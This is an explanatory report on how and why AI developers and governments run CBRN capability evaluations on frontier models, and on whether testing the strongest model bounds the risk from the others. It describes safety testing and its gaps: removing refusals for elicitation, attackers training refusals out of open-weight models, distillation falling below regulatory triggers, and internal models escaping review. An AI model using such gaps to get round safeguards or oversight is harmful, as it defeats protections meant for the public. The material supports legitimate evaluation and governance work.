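# Why CBRN evaluations concentrate on frontier AI models, and whether frontier capability sets an upper bound on misuse risk

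## What is a CBRN evaluation, and what makes a model "frontier"?

A CBRN evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI companies test their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside specialists run further tests. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They get the most thorough tests, while weaker models get lighter tests or none. The usual justification is that the most capable model sets an upper bound on what any model can contribute to misuse. By this reasoning, if the strongest model cannot give dangerous help, no weaker model can, and if it can, developers and governments find out before the ability spreads.

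CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons infect them or use toxins from living things, and radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Testers give some of these more attention than others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, groups biological and chemical weapons in a single category. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because a biological attack could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category, so its judgment about chemical weapons can rest on tests of biology. The framework sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it lists as a subject for further research.

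OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, gives the company's reasons. Governments keep much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon secret, so nobody can fully study nuclear risk outside classified settings, and a person who had the knowledge would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found a similar emphasis, with most descriptions of possible attackers concerning chemical and biological weapons and much less on radiological and nuclear ones. Public evidence about CBRN evaluations is mostly about biology, and it applies poorly to nuclear weapons because fissile material is so hard to get.

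### How the tests work

Automated tests are the cheapest to run. A computer gives the model questions or tasks and marks the answers. LAB-Bench, a widely used set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions, covers everyday research skills such as searching the literature, working with DNA sequences and reading a figure from a paper. The Virology Capabilities Test is narrower and harder, with 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about the practical know-how needed in a virus laboratory. Some newer tests give the model a task rather than a question. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights one in which OpenAI's model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design a check on its results.

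Running such tests takes days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers. Most of the work goes into writing the questions beforehand. Producing the 542 prompts in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) took 15 specialists with doctorates and three rounds of review. Those prompts measure which requests a model refuses, not what it knows, but a good knowledge test takes the same kind of labour. A question set can be reused for every later model until the models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish them.

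In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker, questioning the model at length, following up on weak answers and judging how useful the help would be to someone with bad intentions. In a harmless version, a biologist might ask for a plan for an ordinary experiment, then press the model on which of five possible follow-ups deserves the laboratory time. A multiple-choice test would miss that sort of judgement. Zhang notes, though, that the result depends heavily on who the experts are and what resources they have. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that an assessment combining automated tests with this kind of manual work takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a level of concern, and longer if something worrying turns up.

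A human uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than with the other tools available. The organisers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare their results on the same task. The difference is called the *uplift*. If 30 novices in 100 finish the task with the model and 20 in 100 finish it without, the uplift is ten percentage points. In one trial that Zhang describes, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, novices answered questions on biology and biosecurity. In another, which Marshall and colleagues discuss, novices carried out procedures in a laboratory. The two trials gave rather different results on how much the models helped. A trial needs enough volunteers to distinguish a real difference from chance, staff to supervise and grade them, and sometimes a working laboratory. The Frontier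 Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them from time to time to gauge the overall state of the technology, since repeating them for every model may not be feasible.

Most assessments mix these methods. One example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for several developers, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October 2026, sent first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It ran five sets of knowledge questions, two sets of longer tasks and a refusal test, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio did not run an uplift trial.

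### Safeguards, elicitation and open weights

SecureBio tested several versions of the same model, some with full *safeguards* and others with some or all of them switched off. Safeguards are the measures that stop a capable model from giving dangerous help: trained refusals, input and output filters, monitoring, and checks on who may use it. The 61% figure comes from a version without the filters and counts only the questions the model answered. It describes what the model can do, and an ordinary customer would get much less help.

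Testers want that number because a low score can mislead. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, been prompted badly, or needed a search tool that nobody had connected. Drawing out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*, and it includes better prompts, tools, extra training and the removal of refusals. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often keep "low-refusal" versions for this purpose, since a determined attacker may also find a way past the refusals. Even careful elicitation can miss abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

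How much safeguards matter depends on who holds the model. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) on its own machines and sells access, so it can add a filter or shut an account at any time. An *open-weight* model is one that anybody can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away, so the score without safeguards matters most for these models. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A frontier test can give roughly that much warning before the capability is available in a model anyone can download.

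Biological AI models fall outside this comparison. These specialised models are trained on DNA, protein or other biological data, whereas a chatbot learns mainly from text. Their place on a general capability ranking is a poor guide to what they can do in biology, and the question sets above do not suit them.

### The two levels that companies watch for

Developers judge test scores against *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they must strengthen their protections. A *rule-out* is a finding that a model is far enough below a threshold to need no stronger protections. Most frameworks use two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can help people with basic training produce existing weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to make new weapons.

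Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework each have two capability levels, which OpenAI calls High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

| Developer | Known weapons | Novel weapons | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
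| OpenAI | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats | The model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can carry out the whole making of a biological threat through connected equipment without a human | For known weapons, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate level | A world without generative AI |

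Anthropic's higher level concerns weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading universities, but that without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. At the lower level, the people the model helps need only a basic background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google also has a second, milder level, which its models reach when they create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google's two levels differ in the size of the damage, regardless of whether the weapon is new.

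These definitions change over time. Zhang records that in April 2026 Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons still referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated version among the year's changes. The table uses Anthropic's wording from version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. The company repeated it as Tiers 2 and 3 of its governance framework, and OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation. However, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August, mainly because of its newest models' hacking capabilities.

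As the last column of the table shows, all three companies compare a model with a point in the past. A model released in 2026 can therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold even if a dozen existing chatbots would help a novice just as much. This makes the thresholds closer to a measure of *absolute risk*, the total danger that comes with a model's abilities, than of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Even a very capable model may add almost no marginal risk if a rival has already released an equally capable one.

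By the summer of 2026, two of the three companies were treating their leading models as past the first level. Anthropic applied that level's protections to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged it short of the level for novel weapons, and OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, according to Marshall and colleagues. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but took precautions anyway. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that disagreement comes from differences between the models and how much from differences in the definitions. Caution also plays a part, since OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because it could not rule out the possibility.

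### A frontier that moves

"Frontier" describes a model's rank among other models, so a model can stop being frontier without changing. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was among the strongest models, and the Frontier Model Forum included the model's bioweapons tests among its examples of good practice. In December 2026 it is far behind. SecureBio's plot of Virology Capabilities Test scores for models released since late 2023 shows a steady rise, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 now at the top. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights are the same, so it could still explain everything about a virus that it could in 2025.

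The thresholds, meanwhile, stay roughly where they are, and the frontier has moved across one of them. In April 2025, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. A little over a year later, it classified GPT-5.5 as High. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken GPT-5.5, but a novice could still get as much out of GPT-5.5 as on the day of its release, so it remains above the threshold even though it is no longer at the frontier.

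## Which models are tested in full, and by what rule?

Developers mostly reserve expert red-teaming and uplift trials for their strongest models, but they often run cheaper tests on weaker ones. In October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model for high-volume work, after running four automated tests related to known chemical and biological weapons. It did not bring in human experts or volunteers because, according to its summary of the release, the model was "not at the frontier" (Anthropic, 2026).

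Outside groups also test some open-weight models that lag behind the frontier. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing institute evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind the leading American ones. The institute did not need permission because anyone can download the models. The evaluation mostly covered general performance, security and censorship, and provided little information about weapons.

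### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the safety document Anthropic published with the release. In biology, outsiders contributed mainly by building tests. SecureBio helped write the virology questions and the longer virology tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied two problems based on unpublished data and graded the answers to one. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5 for hacking ability and how well it behaves.

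The British institute and its American counterpart have also tested biological ability, among other subjects, and published joint results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. The American institute has changed its name twice since then and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both institutes need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release, so they tend to test new flagship models from companies willing to give access.

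Even a flagship model may get no outside testing for chemical and biological weapons risk. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of one of Anthropic's strongest models, found that the company had shared a near-final version with outsiders studying other risks, such as the model's ability to act on its own, but had disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but they relied on what the company had published. They considered SecureBio's work on an earlier Anthropic risk report a better example, because outside assessors can check a conclusion properly only if they can see the unpublished data and ask questions about it.

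### Anthropic's old rule

Under Anthropic's former rule, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each model first got a preliminary assessment. It needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that standard if it showed at least a fourfold improvement in *effective compute* on automated tests in the relevant fields, or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. For a model below the standard, the rule was that "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any time.

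Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by finding a better training method, and effective compute measures both kinds of progress on one scale. If a new model does as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times the old model's. The developer could achieve this by quadrupling the compute, or by doubling it and finding methods that make each calculation twice as productive.

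This rule compares each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last release, so small steps add up. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The next four models after a full assessment would have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the assessed model. The first three could be released after the preliminary check, as long as six months had not passed, and the fourth would need a full assessment.

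Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training on a weighted mix of data sets, in subjects such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. A weighted average can hide uneven progress, since a model may improve far more at virology than at coding. The six-month condition, meant to catch gains from better elicitation, was even rougher, because Anthropic had no way to convert those gains into effective compute and used elapsed time instead.

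In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It had finished its most recent round of testing three days late, and said the evaluations were better as a result because the teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before answering.

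A comprehensive assessment required the company to map how an attacker might use the model and to test a version without safety training, allowing for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could get. The company also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. Ideally, the assessment took about a month.

### The rule since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets no multiple of effective compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released to the public. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model weaker than one of these does not meet that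 condition, but it is still covered in the next Risk Report, where Anthropic expects to treat similar models as a group.

The policy gives no figure for "significantly", so Anthropic decides case by case. An employee or auditor with access to the data could have checked the earlier fourfold rule, though outsiders could not, because the company did not publish its models' effective compute. Under the new wording, even insiders could disagree about whether a change is significant. However, the new wording lets Anthropic respond to a jump in biological ability that a general measure would have missed.

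The thresholds also cover fewer types of weapon. In version 2.2 they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in version 3.4 they cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic can therefore satisfy its current policy without publishing anything about radiological or nuclear risk.

Anthropic applies different rules to models it uses only internally. The Risk Report covers an internal model if it could pose risks from misalignment (acting on aims its developer did not intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that a model meets this test, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Chemical or biological weapons capability is not a criterion for including an internal model.

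If Anthropic trained a model far better at biology than anything it had released, but no better at working on its own, it could use the model internally for months without publishing an analysis of its chemical or biological risk. During that time, an employee might misuse the model or a thief might steal its weights. The problem is greater if future models' abilities are uneven. A model with a large lead in biology will probably also be better at research generally, which would bring it into scope, and the Risk Report would then have to assess it against the weapons thresholds too. A model with only specialised gains could still be missed, and even a model in scope could be used for months before its report comes out.

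Strong internal models exist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than its previous frontier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic focused the misalignment part of that month's Risk Report on both models.

### How the comparison works in practice

Anthropic has often compared its smaller models with the frontier when releasing them. It described Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 as "not a frontier model", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that model did not advance the company's capability frontier. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, in September 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a comparison with the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most of the company's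 tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached the threshold either. The company also ran three automated tests related to known weapons, on which the two models scored about the same. But it judged Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 on novel weapons and released it with a narrower set of safeguards. Ranking one model below another can therefore affect both how much the weaker model is tested and how much protection it gets.

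Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological evaluations on Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, saying that the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials, and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. The automated results then came out level with those of Mythos 5, or slightly better. Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 56% for Mythos 5 and 47% for the older Opus 4.8. It passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on both of the longer virology tasks. On Dyno's task of predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble, it matched or beat Mythos 5 in every variant of the test.

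Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, mainly because of how Opus 5 behaved on long projects. The company had asked both models to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign without human help and to deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt, giving up part of the goal, and nothing in another because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic argued that a team trying to replace a scarce expert with Opus 5 would run into the same weakness.

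That may well be right, but the evidence is thin because it compares one run with two and involves an early version of Opus 5. Anthropic also warned that automated tests can miss what matters in real research. That is a reason to have experts work with the model, but Anthropic had left out that step. The decision to test lightly depended on a ranking that those tests could not confirm.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as already past the threshold for known weapons and gave it the matching protections, as it does for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic argues that a model's exact position relative to the threshold matters less once those protections are in place, so the company may discuss it in less detail. Light testing of these models therefore mainly leaves doubt about the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

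### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires testing for any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards do not already address. This covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers an existing model if its conditions of use change enough to make the old assessment out of date, for example because OpenAI wants to publish the weights. Smaller updates and distilled models (compact models trained on the output of larger ones) are covered if their abilities rise unexpectedly. Covered models get automated tests, and OpenAI can add slower "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

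This rule can require thorough testing of a weaker model. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, they were less capable than o3, its best closed model. OpenAI still trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology, to see what an attacker might achieve with it, and found that it fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI tested the model this thoroughly because it could not take the weights back after release.

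Google first set numerical triggers for testing and then dropped them, as Anthropic later did. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, it committed instead to evaluating its most powerful models regularly. It sets an alert level below each critical level, so that a model should reach the alert level before it becomes dangerous. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, applies to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Of the four companies, Meta ties its rule most directly to the whole field. Read literally, its definition would let a model drop out of scope because a competitor had released a better one.

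### What the law requires

Company frameworks were a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. But the laws needed a trigger that regulators could check, and legislators chose computing power.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January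 2027, also uses 10²⁶. Both states impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most specialised biological models fall far below these training thresholds.

Raw compute is easier to verify than effective compute, but it ignores improvements in training methods. A model trained in 2026 with 10²⁵ calculations is much more capable than one trained with the same number in 2023. A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Distillation creates the opposite problem, because a small model can gain ability from a large one with a fraction of the compute and fall below the threshold. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of its act passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer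 to California's.

Neither state prescribes particular tests. California requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, a category that includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons. A company's own choice of what to test in full can therefore become a legal obligation. California's law also covers some of what Anthropic's policy leaves out. A large developer's framework must address risks from the internal use of its models, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. The public does not automatically see those summaries.

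In Europe a developer with several models above the line would owe the full process for each of them, and the EU's Code of Practice offers some relief. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is among the risks that every signatory must assess. A developer may skip some of the work, chiefly the duty to bring in independent outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2.2 of the code's safety chapter sets these conditions, which the developer has to meet separately for each kind of risk:

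- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable ground to think that the risk is higher.

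To qualify, the reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full process with an acceptable result. The developer must also know it well, and under the code, a developer that built both models is assumed to. Finally, the developer must have no other reason to doubt that the reference model's risks are acceptable.

These conditions turn the comparison that Anthropic made for Sonnet 5.5 into a written standard. The standard is stricter in one respect, because the benchmark condition applies to every relevant score rather than to an overall ranking. A lot could depend on the exception for small gains. Opus 5, for example, scored three percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on the virology questions, and someone would have to decide whether that is a material increase in risk. The code also limits what a developer can conclude from comparing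 its model with a rival's, because few companies know enough about a competitor's system to use it as a reference.

### Why not test everything in full?

Cost is the least convincing reason. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 estimated that Anthropic pays scientists who combine biology and machine learning the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, while a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) from the closely related Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50. Automated tests are therefore far cheaper, but at those rates ten experts working full-time for two weeks would cost at most $200,000, which a leading AI company can afford for every release. Cost is a better reason for not repeating laboratory uplift trials.

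Qualified evaluators are harder to find than money, because few specialists can judge work on novel weapons and most of them have other jobs. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the human part of that model's evaluation may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. This was one of the company's most capable models, so even a full assessment can rest on a few people's opinions. Dividing those people among several models would weaken the assessment of the strongest one.

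Release schedules make the shortage worse. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October. Under the old policy, a comprehensive assessment was meant to take a month. If each of these models had needed one, the experts would have done little else, and the company had already learned in 2024 that a crowded schedule produces worse tests. Anthropic now reserves the right to leave out uplift trials for models behind the frontier because such trials are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". Leaving out a trial is sensible if the company already knows roughly what it would find.

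The test material is hazardous. A realistic evaluation needs a version of the model that does not refuse, questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon, and people who can tell whether an answer would work. Each extra human trial gives more people access to some of this hazardous material. Developers must vet the participants, protect the transcripts and keep the questions private, partly for safety and partly because a future model might otherwise learn the answers in training. Government secrecy makes it even less practical to test every model in full for nuclear weapons risks. Rerunning an existing automated test on a weaker model adds little to these dangers, which is one reason cheap tests have spread well beyond the frontier while expensive ones have not.

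## How could testing the strongest model limit the risk from all the others?

Google used the upper-bound argument when it released Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model. It relied on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of Google's critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that Flash "is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro" and was therefore unlikely to reach them either.

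Other organisations have reasoned similarly. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for companies behind the frontier. Under this policy, a company can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of one already tested. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models well below the frontier on broad tests of reasoning and practical tasks "typically bypass" a full assessment.

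### The premises

None of these documents lists everything the argument depends on, so the following premises are a reconstruction:

1. Tests find the strongest model's full ability on hazardous tasks.
2. A model that is stronger in general is at least as strong on every hazardous task.
3. Modification does not reverse the order, so nobody can lift a weaker model above the strongest one by training it further or giving it better tools.
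4. No untested system is stronger than the strongest tested model.

If all four are true and the strongest model is below a capability threshold, every other model is below it too.

The first difficulty is that a model that fails a test may still have the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds and argues that protections must go beyond them, although nobody can be certain how far. This means tests don't provide the upper limit on the strongest model's ability that the upper-bound argument needs. Testers can narrow the gap between measured and actual ability with better elicitation, and they can add a margin for error. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a developer compares two models.

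A model that is better overall will usually be better at hazardous biology too, because reading papers, reasoning through a problem and following long instructions all help with scientific work. For this kind of comparison, the Frontier Model Forum recommends tests whose scores correlate strongly with broader capabilities. But testing the strongest model would not limit the risk from the others if even one weaker model were better at a critical step, and a correlation doesn't rule that out. The Forum also warns that a model can improve in a narrow, dangerous field while its general scores stay about the same.

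The order also has to hold whatever people do to the models after release. The Forum makes exceptions for models trained mainly on biological sequences and for new abilities that might help with laboratory work, even in a model with modest general scores. It also points out that an attacker might combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, which a test of either model alone would miss. Under METR's template, a company similarly loses the lighter treatment if it has specially trained its model on chemical or biological data.

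The last premise is harder to satisfy the more the developer wants to conclude. A company needs to know only its own range to clear its own small models, but to conclude that no model anywhere is dangerous, it would also have to know about its rivals' models, including unreleased ones such as Anthropic's Model 2. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight companies and found no published information on biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies that did publish results used different tests. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

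The conclusion also depends on whether the threshold is set correctly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* defines the critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. If Google has identified that set correctly, a model that lacks part of it should not be able to cause such harm. But if an attacker could succeed using a model with fewer capabilities, some models could be dangerous even if all of them are below the threshold.

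### The mathematics of the limit

Let c(m) be the ability of model m on one hazardous task. No model's ability can be greater than the largest in the group:

c(m) ≤ max c, for every model m

This is true by definition, but it does not identify the model with the largest value. Testers pick the model that ranks highest in general, which can be called s, and measure its ability. Suppose the measured value, ĉ(s), falls short of the true value by at most e, and the threshold is T. The upper-bound argument is then a chain of inequalities:

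c(m) ≤ c(s) ≤ ĉ(s) + e < T

The first inequality holds if the general ranking also holds for this task, still holds after models are modified, and leaves out no stronger model. The second depends on the quality of the tests, and e allows for what they miss. The third is the result the developer hopes for. Developers have to repeat the reasoning for each hazardous task, because a limit on help with biology does not apply to chemistry.

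Suppose a developer has three models called Large, Medium and Small, in order of general ability, and the threshold for stronger protections is 60 on a 100-point scale. Large scores 45, and the testers believe they have missed at most 10 points, so Large's true ability is no higher than 55. If the premises hold, Medium and Small are no higher than 55 either, and the developer can release all three without the stronger protections after testing only Large.

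Suppose that in a later generation of the same three models, Large scores 75, which is above the threshold of 60. Medium and Small are still no higher than 85, but a developer can't determine from that whether either is below 60. Medium could be at 70 and Small at 30, or both could be on the same side of the threshold.

The developer can still use the ranking to skip some tests. If Medium scores below 60 even with the allowance for error, the developer can clear Small without testing it. If Small scores above 60, the developer can assume that Medium and Large are above 60 too.

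For this reason, the most useful model for comparison is the strongest one known to be safe, which may be well behind the frontier. METR's template can use the frontier of early 2024 as a fixed point of comparison. Under the European Commission's code, a developer likewise needs a "safe reference model", which can be any model that meets the code's conditions. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

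All of this concerns how much a model can help in a single attempt. The total risk also depends on how many people try and how often they get past the safeguards. A simple formula for the expected number of additional successful attacks is

total = sum over all models of n(m) × q(m) × u(m)

where n(m) is the number of attempts to misuse model m, q(m) is the share that get past its access checks and safeguards, and u(m) is how much the model then raises the chance of success. If the strongest model raises that chance by U, and no other model raises it by more, then U limits every u(m). It does not limit n(m) or q(m).

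To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people try to misuse Large, 5% of them get past its safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success by two percentage points. The expected number of extra attacks is 100 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1. Small raises the chance by only half a percentage point, but it is an open-weight model, so all 100 people who try can use it without safeguards. The expected number is then 100 × 1 × 0.005, or 0.5. Small accounts for five times as many extra attacks as Large, even though it helps each attacker only a quarter as much. The code accordingly lists the number of users, the way a developer releases a model and the ease of removing its guardrails as sources of risk alongside capability.

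### Three uses of a frontier test

A developer or government might test the strongest model to rule out danger from all models, to get early warning before a capability spreads, or to assign scarce experts where they are most likely to find something. These aims depend on the premises to very different degrees.

| Premise | Ruling out danger everywhere | Early warning | Deciding where to spend effort |
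|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find the full ability | Needed, or else a margin that covers what they miss | Tests must find the ability before it spreads | Not needed |
| Stronger in general means at least as strong on every hazardous task | Needed without exception | New dangerous abilities must usually appear first in the strongest models | A rough tendency is enough |
| Modification does not reverse the order | Needed | Modification must not use up the warning time | Not needed |
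| No untested system is stronger | Needed for every developer's models | The tested models must be among the first to gain the ability | Not needed |

The most ambitious use of testing the strongest model is to rule out danger from all the others, because a single exception would make that conclusion false. This works only while the strongest model is below the threshold. The result also goes out of date as developers release stronger models and users find better ways to draw out the abilities of existing ones.

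If the strongest model instead turns out to be dangerous, testing it gives early warning. Governments and companies can then use the diffusion lag to improve their defences, provided the tests work fast enough. An occasional exception to the ranking matters less here, because a warning that works for most capabilities is still useful.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out a model of how late such a warning might be. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, on which a model's true level at time t is y(t) and the threshold is y\*. The sensitivity of the tests, r, describes how good they are at detecting danger at each level of the scale. If r is the same at every level, the chance that the tests have found nothing above the threshold is

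P(no alarm) = exp(−r × (y(t) − y\*)), once y(t) is above y\*

With a sensitivity of 2, a model half a unit above the threshold has a 37% chance of escaping detection. At one unit the chance is 14%, and at two units it is 2%. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier advances one unit a year and open-weight models are a year behind. When the first open-weight model reaches the threshold, the frontier is one unit above it, and there is still a 14% chance that nobody has detected a model above it. If open-weight models were only six months behind, that chance would be 37%.

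Better tests reduce the delay, but testers have to decide where on the scale to improve them. Tests for dangers far beyond current models will be ready when needed but detect little today, while tests near the current frontier soon become too easy. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing investment between the two. They also find that competition between developers can lengthen the delay. Their single scale is a strong simplification, because a real model might be ahead in one dangerous skill and behind in another. A warning based on one skill could then come too late for the other.

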